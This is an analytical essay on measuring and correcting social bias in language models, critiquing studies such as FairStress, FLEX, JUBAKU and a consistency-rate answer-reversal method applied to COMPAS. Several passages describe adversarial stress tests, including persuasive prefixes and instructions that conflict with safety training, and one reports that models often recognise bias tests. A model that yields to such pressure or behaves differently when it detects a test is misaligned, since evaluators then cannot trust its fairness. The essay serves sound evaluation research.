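| Version of the question | Unbiased answers | Change (points) | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.3% | | |
| Presented as hypothetical | 57.2% | −0.1 | −7.0 to +3.1 |
| Presented as academic | 57.2% | −0.1 | −12.2 to +7.8 |
| Identical circumstances assumed | 50.5% | −6.8 | −11.4 to −3.4 |
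| Related sentence added | 43.0% | −14.3 | −27.5 to −5.7 |
| Attribute negated | 49.6% | −7.7 | −12.0 to +3.3 |
| Groups in reverse order | 56.2% | −1.1 | −4.7 to +0.5 |

Averaged over all six variants, the share of unbiased answers fell by 1.7 points for the DeepSeek model and by 9.4 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo, with the other models in between. Salimian and colleagues report these as drops of 3.0% to 14.6% relative to each model's starting score. Three variants accounted for most of the effect, but the academic framing made GPT-4o-mini less biased, by 7.8 points. The original questions had already exposed a lot of bias. GPT-4.1-mini, the newest of the OpenAI models, gave biased answers to 67% of them.

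Individual answers can change even when the average score barely does. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 64.4% whichever group came first. Yet in one example from Salimian and colleagues, the model declined to say whether tall or skinny people were more dishonest, then chose tall people when the order was reversed. Presumably, changes in the opposite direction offset changes like this one. A paired test would have counted both kinds of change, but they used a chi-square test meant for two separate samples. Since a model tends to answer two versions of a question the same way, that test probably understates how reliable the larger drops are.

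### Does the new version ask the same question?

The method depends on each variant keeping the meaning of its original. Salimian and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, compare every variant with its original and discard any whose meaning differed. In a sample of 534 variants, Claude rejected 41, most of them negations. The researchers checked the sample by hand and agreed with its decisions.

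But they instructed Claude to disregard introductory context, which is the only thing that changes in four of the six transformations, so the check could hardly have caught a preamble that altered the question. Asking a model to assume identical circumstances arguably alters the question, because it rules out poverty or poor schooling as an explanation and leaves only the groups themselves. The related sentence can be suggestive too. GPT-4o-mini refused to choose between men and women on laziness, then chose men after a sentence about both being "portrayed as degraded". These results are good evidence that a model's refusals are fragile, but weaker evidence that the model already had a particular stereotype.

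The scoring rule for "why" questions adds to the doubt because it counts any explanation as biased. When asked why one ethnic group had more sexually transmitted disease than another, Llama 3.1 8B cited poverty and poor access to health care. Many readers would not call this answer prejudiced, although it accepted an unproven premise.

### Why a few examples are an unreliable cure

Salimian and colleagues also tested their variants as a remedy. They added seven questions with approved answers to the prompt, one for each category of social group, without changing the model's weights. The results were inconsistent, and in some cases the models became worse at rejecting biased questions. Fine-tuning on the same kind of material worked much better, but it requires access to the weights or a vendor that offers fine-tuning.

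One likely reason is that examples can teach a model which answer to give without teaching it when that answer is right. *One Example Is Enough to Pass Fairness Benchmarks* (Deng, Arif and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single solved example in the prompt raised the BBQ accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B from 79.9% to 99.0% without making the model fairer. The seven examples in Salimian's prompt all end in a short refusal or denial. A model can easily copy that pattern when the next question resembles the examples and drop it when the wording changes.

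### Arguing with the answer

A model may give the same answer to both versions of a case and still be more likely to change it for one group than for the other. *FairStress*, a benchmark that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in October 2026, measures how readily a model changes its answer. It contains 300 scenarios across 29 domains. Each scenario has two candidates, such as two engineers applying for one job or two patients who need the last dose of a scarce drug. In some scenarios one candidate is clearly stronger, and in others neither is.

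Each test adds a persuasive statement, which Ai2 calls an adversarial prefix. It may appeal to authority, popular opinion, the law or past injustice, for example by reporting that a senior leader has recommended Candidate B. Every prefix has a counterpart that makes the same kind of case for the other candidate, so the tester can compare how often an argument succeeds when it favours different groups. Some scenarios omit identity, while others convey it through a name, an indirect hint or an explicit label. The combinations produce more than 13 million test cases, so Ai2 also offers a subset of 50,000.

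Ai2's standard, symmetric fairness, requires a model to judge everyone by the same criteria and to be equally hard to talk out of a well-supported decision, whichever group stands to gain. Suppose a model picks the stronger candidate in all 100 cases when that candidate is white and in all 100 when the candidate is Black, so its flip rate is zero. If the same argument then changes 10 of the decisions in favor of white candidates and 25 of those in favor of Black candidates, the model fails the standard by 15 percentage points. A firm whose managers add comments to applications would see that difference in its hiring, although an ordinary swap test would not have detected it.

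Ai2 tested open and commercial models, including the Claude, GPT, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Olmo families. When prompts contained no demographic information, the models chose the stronger candidate at nearly the same rate across equivalent versions and split almost evenly when neither was stronger. As identity became more explicit, their behaviour became less symmetric, and the same argument was more or less likely to change a decision depending on which group it favoured. Ai2 also found differences in how models explained decisions involving demographic information.

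The standard reflects one view of fairness, as Ai2 acknowledges. Someone who thinks past discrimination should count in a candidate's favour would expect an argument about historical disadvantage to work better for one group than for another, and would not call that a fault. This objection is weaker when the prefix reports a manager's preference, because a candidate's group has no bearing on how much that preference should count.

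*In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) found a similar asymmetry when the identity was part of the model's assigned role. Two models discussed a question, and one was told to take on a demographic identity. Having any identity generally made that model less likely to give way in a disagreement, and the size of the effect depended on the group.

A model's probabilities can expose a hidden preference even when the prompt contains no argument. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, the commercial decision model Jev chose "unknown" 99.5% of the time, so its bias scores were close to zero. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also examined the probabilities behind those answers. When they asked whether a judge or a line cook spoke proper English, Jev assigned 64% to "unknown", 36% to the judge and nothing to the cook. In all eleven categories, the probability it assigned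 to named people leaned towards the stereotype.

### Prompts written to provoke

In *FLEX*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether models stay fair under openly hostile prompts. They rewrote items from BBQ, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet as multiple-choice questions whose correct answer is that there is not enough information. They then applied one kind of pressure to each of 3,145 items: a persona for the model, instructions that conflicted with its safety training, or typing errors or changed wording.

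Llama 3 8B answered 66.6% of the original items correctly but only 36.5% of the adversarial ones. Conflicting instructions lowered its accuracy the most, from 73.4% to 19.5%. GPT-4o's overall accuracy fell less, from 84.8% to 78.4%. Altered wording affected it the most, lowering its accuracy from 79.3% to 65.4%. Under conflicting instructions, GPT-4o's accuracy stayed at about 91%, but 6.4% of its correct answers became wrong, so a similar number of wrong answers must have become correct.

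These figures describe a worst case because Jung and colleagues kept an item only if GPT-3.5 had answered it fairly without pressure and then usually failed under the chosen attack. Some rewordings also changed the question by pushing the model to pick one of the two groups, although it could still decline. The drop would probably be smaller for a random set of questions and attacks.

Adversarial tests can also reveal stereotypes that English-language benchmarks do not cover. For *JUBAKU* (Shiotani, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026), native Japanese speakers wrote short conversations, each with a biased and an unbiased reply for the model to choose between. In one, a user with a Japanese name wants help greeting a white exchange student. The biased reply offers a greeting in English, on the assumption that a white student speaks English.

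Nine models that work in Japanese chose the unbiased reply only 13% to 33% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, and human judges reached 91%. On three Japanese benchmarks adapted from English ones, the same models mostly scored between 50% and just over 80%.

Scores below chance partly reflect how Shiotani and colleagues chose the items. They tried every conversation on GPT-4o, let the writers revise it up to three times if GPT-4o gave the unbiased reply, and discarded it if GPT-4o never failed. Because the test set contains only conversations that GPT-4o failed, the scores do not mean that models would fail on 77% of ordinary Japanese conversations. Revisions aimed at GPT-4o also lowered the accuracy of other models, which is more telling because it suggests that the models share some stereotypes.

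### Recognised tests, ambiguous names and biased judges

Critics of these methods can reasonably object that nobody talks to a model this way, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. To check for such recognition, Vohra and Ravikiran had five current models rank one profile under four names, then asked each model in a separate session what the request had been for. The models described it in their own words as a test of bias or fairness 89% of the time. They also ranked the four candidates equal every time, but they did the same when candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The ties may therefore reflect identical content rather than recognition of a test, and in either case they don't show how the models treat race.

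Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the comparison by mixing profiles of different quality, so that no single prompt looked like a test. They made each race appear equally often at every quality level. With this design, the models' responses mentioned being tested, unprompted, only 2% of the time, and still showed no reliable racial difference. To check that the method could detect a difference, the researchers planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings. The method measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but it could not reliably detect disparities of 0.10 or less.

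When prompts are hostile by design, it matters whether similar text could reach the model in use, and disguising the prompts does not help. A jailbreak is unlikely to appear in a hospital's triage queue, but a note saying that a senior colleague prefers one candidate is ordinary office correspondence. A failure caused by such a note is therefore a better reason to change a system than a failure caused by a jailbreak.

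Names can suggest social class as well as race, and Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their design cannot separate the two. This matters because models also give stereotyped answers about class. On BBQ's ambiguous questions about rich and poor people, the decision model Clef scored 36.9 on a scale where 0 means no bias and 100 means every answer follows the stereotype.

Whether the model associated a name with race or with poverty may not matter much to an applicant who lost an interview because of it. But the difference matters to whoever has to correct the model, since an instruction to ignore race might not change its reaction to class. A tester can learn more by conveying race in several ways, as FairStress does, or by comparing names that suggest different classes within one racial group.

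Free text usually needs a judge, which is often another model with its own biases. Salimian and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, one of the models they were testing. They checked 420 of its 16,170 verdicts by hand and found 14 mistakes, an error rate of 3.3%. That is small compared with a 14-point drop but larger than the 1.1-point effect of reversing the groups.

Recent judges may be less sensitive to identity than older ones. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that notes about different identity groups affected judges the same way a neutral note did, whereas an earlier study had found the largest effects for female and refugee identities. The newer judges still changed some verdicts when a response cited an authority, so a model that adds more citations for one group could distort the comparison between groups.

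A formula can replace the judge, but it measures less. *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026) scores the persuasive force of a message as P = A + C + 0.1 × I, where A measures words of agency, C measures certainty and hedging, and I measures imperatives. The same text always gets the same score, but the formula has no term for warmth, so the study also uses a language model to rate each pair of messages for differences in warmth and three other qualities. The study treats neither measure as a validated definition of fairness.

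## Does reversing inconsistent answers make a model fairer?

Gregio and colleagues use attribute swaps both to expose bias and to correct a model's answers automatically. Their method submits altered copies of a record to the model and reverses the original answer if too few copies get the same one. In their experiment, this narrowed most of the gaps between Black and white defendants. However, their equations imply that the method reverses the direction of racial bias in individual cases rather than removing it.

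### The rule

The method applies to yes-or-no questions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let x be a record, x₁ to x_N its altered copies, and F(x, P) the model's answer to x under prompt P. The consistency rate is:

CR = (1/N) × Σ [F(xᵢ, P) = F(x, P)]

The square brackets equal 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they differ. The user chooses a threshold t between 0 and 1, and the final answer is:

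- F(x, P) if CR ≥ t
- 1 − F(x, P) if CR < t

If the model predicts that a defendant will reoffend and makes the same prediction for five of eight copies, the consistency rate is 0.625. That is below the threshold of 0.9, so the method changes the final answer to "will not reoffend". The method needs only the model's answers, so it would also work with a closed model.

Gregio and colleagues adapted the idea from a defence against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model. The defence rescales the input and looks for anomalous predictions. A low consistency rate is a reason to distrust an answer but only weak evidence that the opposite answer is right, so detecting a suspicious answer is easier than correcting it.

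### The experiment

In the test, two small open-weight models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, predicted whether each defendant in the COMPAS data would reoffend. Each record listed the defendant's sex, age and race, three counts of juvenile and other charges, the description and degree (misdemeanour or felony) of the current charge, and the COMPAS score. That score averages 6.16 for the African-American defendants and 3.74 for the Caucasian ones, so a model could predict reoffending at different rates for the two groups without using the race field.

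One of the eight prompts was balanced, with four examples showing a reoffender and a non-reoffender of each race. Others were deliberately biased, including the one that linked reoffending to African-American defendants.

Gregio and colleagues varied sex, race and charge degree in every record. Each attribute has two values, so there were eight versions of each record. They set the threshold at 0.9 after higher values brought no further overall improvement on a small validation set.

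The table gives the gaps between the two racial groups in Llama 3 8B's answers, in percentage points, averaged over the eight prompts.

| Gap in | Before | After | Prompts under which it narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictions | 25.1 | 8.6 | 8 of 8 |
| True positive rate | 23.5 | 9.1 | 7 of 8 |
| False positive rate | 19.6 | 5.8 | 8 of 8 |
| Precision | 9.6 | 17.4 | 0 of 8 |
| Accuracy | 3.6 | 4.4 | 3 of 8 |

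The largest improvement was 27 points, and it occurred twice. Under the prompt that tied reoffending to African-American defendants, the gap in positive predictions fell from 34 points to 7. Under a prompt whose examples differed only in race, the gap in true positive rates fell from 30 points to 3. Reversing answers helped least under the prompt that instructed the model to be unbiased. The gap in positive predictions fell only from 15 points to 12, and the gap in true positive rates widened from 12 to 15.

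The precision gap widened under every prompt, in the worst case from 8 points to 25. Some widening was to be expected, because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in ProPublica's file reoffended, and equal error rates produce unequal precision when base rates differ. If a model flagged 65% of reoffenders and 30% of non-reoffenders in both groups, its flags would be right for 69% of the Black defendants and 58% of the white defendants it flagged, an 11-point precision gap. The headline figure of 27 points doesn't account for the wider precision gap, although the paper acknowledges it when discussing thresholds.

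Because the gaps are absolute, one of 9 points after the correction could favour either group.

### One dissent is enough

The analysis below is an inference from the two equations. Gregio and colleagues report results only for groups, so their data cannot confirm it directly.

With eight versions, a single differing answer lowers the consistency rate to 7/8, or 0.875, which is below the threshold of 0.9, so the answer is reversed. Suppose the model answers "will reoffend" for a Black man charged with a felony and for six of the other versions of his record, but "will not reoffend" for the version describing a white woman charged with a misdemeanour. The man's final answer is then "will not reoffend", even though seven of the eight versions got "will reoffend".

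Now suppose the white woman is a real defendant. If the eight versions are the full set of combinations, she has the same eight records as he does. Only one of them gets her original answer, so her consistency rate is 1/8 and her final answer becomes "will reoffend". The same reasoning applies to the other six versions. Whenever the eight answers are not unanimous, each version's answer differs from at least one other, so the rule reverses all eight.

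The flip rate therefore stays the same. When two versions of a record received different answers, the correction swaps those answers, so they still differ. If the model was harsher on the Black version of a record, the corrected output is harsher on the white version.

This conclusion requires that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. It also requires that the eight versions are the full set, which the paper's list of attributes and values suggests. It holds whether or not the original counts as one of its own eight versions, because at least one of the other seven would still get a different answer, and 6/7 is also below 0.9.

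A lower threshold would treat individuals more equally. With t = 0.8 and a split of seven to one, the rule changes only the minority answer, so all eight versions end up with the majority's answer. With t = 0.6, every split except four to four ends in agreement. Gregio and colleagues chose the threshold based on gaps between groups, and at the setting they found best, the rule never makes disagreeing versions agree.

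Adding versions also changes how the rule works, because with 16 versions, one differing answer leaves a rate of 0.94 and the original answer stands. In a test with the first prompt, runs with 16 and 32 versions reduced the gaps more than runs with eight. But the larger runs also used more attributes, which the paper does not name, so it is unclear what caused the improvement.

### Why the group figure improves

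The same rule can narrow a group gap while leaving individual bias in place. Suppose that for 10% of the defendants in each group, the model answers 1 ("will reoffend") for the Black version of the record and 0 for the white version. For the other 90%, race doesn't affect the answer. Among these, 60% of Black defendants and 45% of white defendants get 1 because of other features, such as earlier charges.

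| | Black defendants who get 1 | White defendants who get 1 | Gap | Records whose answer depends on race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 64% | 40.5% | 0.235 | 10%, to the disadvantage of Black defendants |
| After reversal | 54% | 50.5% | 0.035 | 10%, to the disadvantage of white defendants |
| Both versions get 1 | 64% | 50.5% | 0.135 | None |
| Both versions get 0 | 54% | 40.5% | 0.135 | None |

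Reversal produces by far the smallest gap, but one defendant in ten still gets an answer that depends on race. Clearing the Black defendants in this 10% removes the original bias. Flagging the white defendants adds a new bias, because they would not have been flagged if they were Black. This new bias happens to offset most of the gap that came from earlier charges and other features.

Let r be the gap that comes from other features and d the share of records whose answer depends on race, always to the disadvantage of Black defendants. The gap is r + d before the correction, r if both versions of a record get the same answer, and |r − d| after reversal. Reversal gives a smaller gap than giving both versions the same answer whenever d is less than 2r. If r is zero, the gap after reversal is the same size as before but in the opposite direction, and a table of absolute values would show no change.

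Gregio and colleagues dismiss the simpler remedy of deleting the sensitive attributes because other features still carry the same information implicitly. The objection is fair, but it also applies to their rule, since the altered copies keep the same earlier charges and COMPAS score. Deleting race would at least ensure that two records differing only in race get the same answer.

### Could the reversal be justified?

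Someone who thinks that arrest records overstate the risk posed by Black defendants might prefer the gap of 0.035. An older technique, reject option classification, is explicitly designed for this goal. When a model is unsure, the technique assigns the favourable answer to members of the disadvantaged group and the unfavourable answer to everyone else. Reversal has the same effect on the 10% in the example above.

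A court using the older technique decides which group to favour and by how much, whereas with reversal both depend on the model's existing bias. Suppose the 10% were records for which the white version gets 1 and the Black version gets 0. The correction would then widen the gap from 0.035 to 0.235, making matters worse by both standards. This is a realistic possibility, since most of the recent models in the hiring test by Gao and colleagues favoured Black names.

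In *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness*, Lohia, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2018) tested a correction that gives both versions the same answer. It identifies members of the disadvantaged group who would probably have received a better result if they belonged to the other group, and gives them that result. To avoid overcompensating, it changes only the cases with the strongest apparent bias and stops once it meets a target for group parity.

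Lohia and colleagues compared their method with reject option classification on six tasks, two of them from COMPAS, using conventional classifiers. The reject option brought the groups' rates of favourable results closer together in five of the six. But it sometimes increased the share of people whose result depended on their race, sex or age, which their method never did. So the conflict in the worked example also occurs in real data, though this evidence comes from much simpler models than Llama.

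A majority vote also gives every version of a record the same answer, because all versions share the same eight votes. A tie requires a fixed default, such as "will not reoffend" or referral to a person.

The guarantee disappears if each version of a prompt is decided by a separate set of votes. Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025), in *Prompt Fairness*, asked a 7-billion-parameter model to predict people's incomes from prompts that another model had rephrased in the supposed styles of Black and white men and women. They then took a majority vote over several rephrasings, but separately for each group, so some difference between groups could remain. The largest divergence between two groups' answers, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions, fell from 0.16 to about 0.09.

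### How much of the gap comes from the race field?

The eight prompts closely resemble those in *Fairness of ChatGPT* (Li, Zhang and Zhang, 2023), which tested GPT-3.5-turbo on COMPAS. *Fairness of ChatGPT* found a gap in positive predictions of 26 to 33 points, depending on the prompt, yet only 3% to 6% of the answers changed when the researchers swapped the defendant's race. Deliberately biased examples did not widen the gap, which was 25.8 to 30.0 points under the four biased prompts and 28.6 to 32.6 under the other four.

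Based on these figures, any correction using race swaps could have removed only part of GPT-3.5's gap, because the rest came from features other than race. Under the first prompt, the gap was 31.5 points, and swapping race changed 5.4% of the answers. Even if every change went against Black defendants, giving both versions the same answer would narrow the gap by only 5 or 6 points, and reversing the answers would narrow it by about 11.

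Llama 3 8B must have behaved differently. Reversing a share of a group's answers can change that group's rate of positive predictions by at most that share, so to narrow a gap by 27 points, the rule had to reverse an average of at least 13.5% of the answers in the two groups. Either Llama's answers depended on race far more often than GPT-3.5's, or many of the reversals came from changes in sex and charge degree. Gregio and colleagues do not report how many answers they reversed or which attribute caused the reversals.

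Swapping race still changes some answers in newer models. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) built 200 pairs of cases from COMPAS records, changing the defendant's name or race within each pair. GPT-5.2 gave different answers in 7.5% of the pairs (95% confidence interval 4.6% to 12.0%). In separate control pairs, changing punctuation or a single synonym altered about 5% of answers, so much of the 7.5% may reflect general sensitivity to wording. A rule that reverses an answer whenever one altered version gets a different answer would treat all of it as bias.

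### When the dissent is random

A dissenting answer may also be due to random variation. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a medical agent ten times on each of 16 invented cases. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs, and this rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. Three of four locally run models stopped varying when they always chose the highest-scoring token, but a vendor-hosted model still varied. Gregio and colleagues do not state which token-selection setting they used.

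If the answers did vary at random, the reversal rule could turn a fairly confident, unbiased prediction into nearly a coin toss. Suppose a model answers "will reoffend" with a probability of 0.9, whatever the defendant's race, sex or charge degree. Eight independent answers would then be unanimous only 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). In all other cases the rule reverses the original answer, so the final answer would be "will reoffend" 53% of the time. A majority vote over the same eight answers would give "will reoffend" more than 99% of the time.

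Real answers to similar prompts are not fully independent, so voting helps less than this calculation suggests. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that a majority vote over five runs removed 39% of the random disagreement (confidence interval 18% to 64%).

### Charge degree is not a protected attribute

A court may legitimately consider that a felony is more serious than a misdemeanour. Basu and Chakraborty treat the facts of a case as relevant to the decision, and their template for criminal cases includes severity. Gregio and colleagues vary charge degree together with race and sex, and count any change in the answer as a sign of bias.

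Suppose a model ignores race and sex. In a borderline case, it predicts reoffending (1) if the charge is a felony but not (0) if it is a misdemeanour. Four of the eight versions get 1 and four get 0, so every version has a consistency rate of 0.5 and the rule reverses them all. A defendant with the same record is now predicted to reoffend if charged with a misdemeanour but not if charged with a felony. The rule has over-corrected by reversing a difference that the task may well require.

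Reversing inconsistent answers could also make the racial gaps look smaller. If Black defendants in the data face felony charges more often, reversing the predictions in those cases lowers Black defendants' rate of positive predictions relative to white defendants'. This would appear in the table as an improvement in racial fairness, although the model's treatment of race had not changed.

Leaving out charge degree would solve this problem. Four versions would remain, and one differing result would still reverse the answer, since 3/4 agreement is below 0.9.

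### How firm are the numbers?

The paper reports neither error bars nor the number of defendants tested. A gap in positive predictions could have a 95% margin of error of about 4 points with 1,000 people in each group, or about 14 points with 100 in each. The drop from 15 points to 12 when the model was instructed to be unbiased could easily be due to chance. The 27-point improvements are much less likely to be due to chance, but they are the best of 40 results (five metrics under eight prompts), so chance may have enlarged them.

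Other studies of COMPAS better indicate how precise their results are. *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML* (2023) reports a spread for each gap, such as 0.3 points for a 42.3-point gap in positive predictions. Lohia and colleagues repeated their experiments on 25 random splits of the data, which also indicates how much the results depend on the particular defendants.

Fairness scores also depend on the make-up of the test set. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that language-model methods scored 36% to 138% better on fairness when the test set contained equal numbers from each group and with each outcome than when it kept the real proportions. Gregio and colleagues do not describe the make-up of their test set.

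Some details of the paper are also hard to reconcile. In one place it describes the examples in the fifth prompt as alternating between the races, and in another as showing only one race. It also reports that most gaps kept shrinking at thresholds above 0.9. With eight versions, every threshold from 0.9 to 1 produces the same rule, so the gaps could keep shrinking there only if the answers varied between runs or the test used a different number of versions.

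Gregio and colleagues compared their method with one alternative, fine-tuning with Lochab's published recipe, which widened the gaps by up to 17 points. This result is a useful warning about fine-tuning on biased data, but it doesn't show whether reversal is better than a majority vote or simply deleting race. The 2026 comparison covers sixteen methods for reducing bias, including three that use evolutionary search to choose examples for the prompt, but it does not cover reversal. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication or follow-up of the method.

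The paper's claim that larger models are more biased has even less support. It rests on the finding that gaps were on average 55% larger in Llama 3 8B than in Llama 2 7B. But the two models are almost the same size, and they differ in training data and methods, as Gregio and colleagues acknowledge. A less capable model can also have small gaps simply because it answers "no" for everyone, which gives both groups the same rate of positive predictions and the same error rates.

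Tests on more models do not show a simple relationship between size and fairness. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) tested models of various sizes on a COMPAS task and found no clear trend in one fairness ratio, whether or not the prompt mentioned race, although the largest models did slightly worse than COMPAS itself. In Basu and Chakraborty's main test, on invented cases from ten fields, demographic swaps changed 2% of the answers from Mistral-Small-24B, 5% from Qwen3-32B and 2% from GPT-OSS-120B. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

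## Does averaging over swapped versions remove the bias?

A correction can randomize the person's protected attribute instead of reversing a suspicious answer. It removes the attribute from the text, inserts one drawn at random and gets a prediction from the model, then repeats this a few times and returns the majority answer. *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* (Cotta and Maddison, 2024; final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) developed this approach and called it out-of-context prompting. In the paper's tests, it narrowed most of the gaps measured, but it does not guarantee that a person would get the same answer whatever their race or sex.

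### Deleting the attribute

The simplest way to hide an attribute is to delete the words that state it, but other words in the text can still reveal it. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of this with classifiers, far simpler than today's language models, that were trained to recognise 28 occupations from online biographies. Deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" shrank the gaps between men and women in true positive rates. However, the classifiers still tended to do worse at recognising women compared with men in occupations with fewer women. The correlation between an occupation's share of women and its gap was 0.82 to 0.86 before the deletion and 0.71 to 0.74 after it.

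Language models can identify ethnicity and sex from indirect clues. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men and women of four ethnic groups in Singapore to 100 résumés without names. The models identified ethnicity from these details with F1 scores of at least 0.925 and sex with scores of at least 0.911. (F1 combines precision and the true positive rate, and 1 is perfect.) The details also affected decisions. When 18 models compared each résumé with a version without the added details, the win rates of the best-treated and worst-treated groups differed by 6.5 percentage points on average. Some of that difference may be legitimate, since a robotics club can suggest a useful skill. But when the résumés differed only in the stated language, which no job required, the Chinese-associated version won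 most often in all four models tested.

A recruiter could also delete the languages, so Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, gave 620 Australian résumés an identical language line and varied only the prose about community work and interests. Nine open-weight models still identified the intended ethnic background 75.7% of the time. When the cues were faint, the figure ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across models. Yet the models' suitability scores for minority and Anglo versions differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. Models that can infer someone's background don't necessarily act on it, so leftover cues justify testing for bias but don't prove it.

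In their emergency triage audit, Young and Matthews removed patients' names, ages and sex and made the pronouns neutral. The flip rate fell from 11.7% to 0.5% for Gemini-3-Flash and from 9.9% to 4.8% for GPT-4.1-Nano, but it hardly changed for DeepSeek-V3.1 (12.0% to 11.9%) and rose from 43.8% to 63.5% for Nemotron-3-Super. The two masked versions of a file should be nearly identical, so most of the remaining flips are probably random, and their direction is more informative than their rate. Before masking, DeepSeek gave the less urgent level to the female version 2.15 times as often as to the male version. After masking, it gave the less urgent level to both versions equally often, so masking seems to have removed its bias between the sexes but not its random variation.

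Deleting one attribute doesn't change how a model reacts to other details. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, found that certain details about patients changed the assigned urgency level whether the wording was positive or negative. A college can also suggest race. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) uses Howard University and Morehouse College for this purpose, though a college also signals prestige.

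### Why the same person can still get two answers

A court record with a race field has a fixed set of swapped versions, so a single vote can include all of them. A biography has no such field, and biographers may describe men and women with the same career differently. A faithful swap therefore has to change more than the pronouns, and the original text may lack the facts needed to write the new version.

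Suppose a model has to recognise surgeons from their biographies. Half the surgeons of each sex mostly operate and half mostly teach. The men's biographies always mention operations, but the women's do so only for those who mostly operate. The model answers "surgeon" if the text mentions operations and "nurse" otherwise. A perfect rewriter then gives each biography a random sex. When it rewrites a man's biography as a woman's, the text doesn't show whether he mostly operates or teaches, so the rewriter leaves the operations out half the time.

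| Share who get "surgeon" | Original text | One random rewrite | Majority of three rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100% | 75% | 84% |
| Women who mostly operate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Women who mostly teach | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| All women | 50% | 75% | 75% |

One random rewrite gives men and women the same rate of right answers, 75%, but an individual's chance can still depend on gender. A woman who mostly teaches has a 50% chance of the right answer, while the same person described as a man would have a 75% chance.

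Swapped copies can avoid this problem during training, because the model learns from many people's texts, which would include every variation if the data were unlimited, but at inference time the model has only one person's text.

### Stratified invariance

Cotta and Maddison therefore aim for a weaker property than counterfactual invariance. Let Z be the protected attribute, Ŷ(z) the prediction a person would get if the attribute were z, and S some further fact that sorts people into strata, such as their occupation. Predictions are stratified invariant if, for every answer y, every stratum s and any two values z and z′:

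P(Ŷ(z) = y | S = s) = P(Ŷ(z′) = y | S = s)

If S is occupation, the model must answer "surgeon" for the same share of surgeons whether they were all men or all women.

The choice of S determines how strict this requirement is. If S is the same for everyone, there is only one stratum, and the predictions need only have the same overall distribution for each value of the attribute. If S contains everything that affects the prediction, including chance, each stratum holds a single individual and the requirement becomes counterfactual invariance. Adding facts to S moves the requirement from the first case towards the second. In the example, if S also recorded whether a surgeon mostly operates or teaches, that would determine what the rewriter leaves out, and men and women who teach would each have a 50% chance.

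Nobody can observe what a real person's prediction would have been under another race or sex, but a tester can still check the property on ordinary data if S is an adjustment set. This requires that, among people with the same S, the attribute a person actually has is unrelated to the predictions they would get under each value of it, and that each such group includes people with every value. The property then holds exactly when predictions are independent of the attribute within every group. This condition is statistical parity when S is empty and equalised odds when S is the true label.

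Their theorem gives a procedure that makes any model's predictions stratified invariant, however biased the model is:

1. Work out the person's attribute from the text and S.
2. Draw a new attribute at random, independently of everything else, and then draw a text that the same person could have had with that attribute.
3. Return the model's prediction for the new text.

The theorem assumes that the text and S together reveal the original attribute exactly. It also assumes that the rewriter produces each possible new text with the correct probability, given the original text and S. If x is the original text and x⁺ the new one, the proof rests on this step:

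Σₓ P(x⁺ | x, s) × P(x | s) = P(x⁺ | s)

The left side describes rewriting the text of a random person from a stratum. The sum runs over all possible originals, so the result does not depend on the original attribute. Each group therefore gets the same mix of rewritten texts and the same mix of predictions.

This guarantee covers one random rewrite, not a majority vote. Cotta and Maddison suggest voting because single predictions vary a lot, but in the surgeon example a vote among three rewrites brings back a gap of 9 points. Each man has a 75% chance, which voting raises. The women's 75% is an average of 100% for some and 50% for others, and voting changes neither figure. With very many votes the gap would approach 25 points, half the original gap of 50. A more detailed S would reduce this effect.

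### One biography, step by step

De-Arteaga and colleagues give an invented biography of Nancy Lee, a registered nurse. One sentence states her job, and the text after it describes her degree from Lehigh University and her experience in weight-loss surgery, patient support, education and diabetes. The model sees only the text after that sentence and has to decide whether she is a nurse or a surgeon. The following invented outputs illustrate how out-of-context prompting would handle this task.

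1. **Guessing S.** Here S is the person's occupation, which is also what the user wants to know. The model makes a first guess, say "nurse".
2. **Obfuscation.** A prompt casts the model as a text obfuscation expert at a security company and asks it to hide every direct or indirect sign of sex. The prompt includes the guess as secret information, which the new text must fit but not disclose. The model might write: "A Lehigh graduate with long experience of weight-loss surgery, patient support, education and diabetes."
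3. **Addition.** Software picks a sex at random, say male. A second prompt casts the model as a writing assistant and asks it to add the missing detail. The text now begins "Daniel, a Lehigh graduate" and uses "he".
4. **Prediction.** The model reads the new text under the ordinary task prompt and chooses "nurse" or "surgeon".
5. **Vote.** Steps 2 to 4 run three times, with the instructions worded differently at random. If the answers are "nurse", "surgeon" and "nurse", the final answer is "nurse".

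Cotta and Maddison remove the attribute and add a new one in separate steps because a model told to replace it in one step may overlook subtle references to it. But with only three draws per biography, one biography in four will get the same inserted sex every time, so its vote will not average over the sexes.

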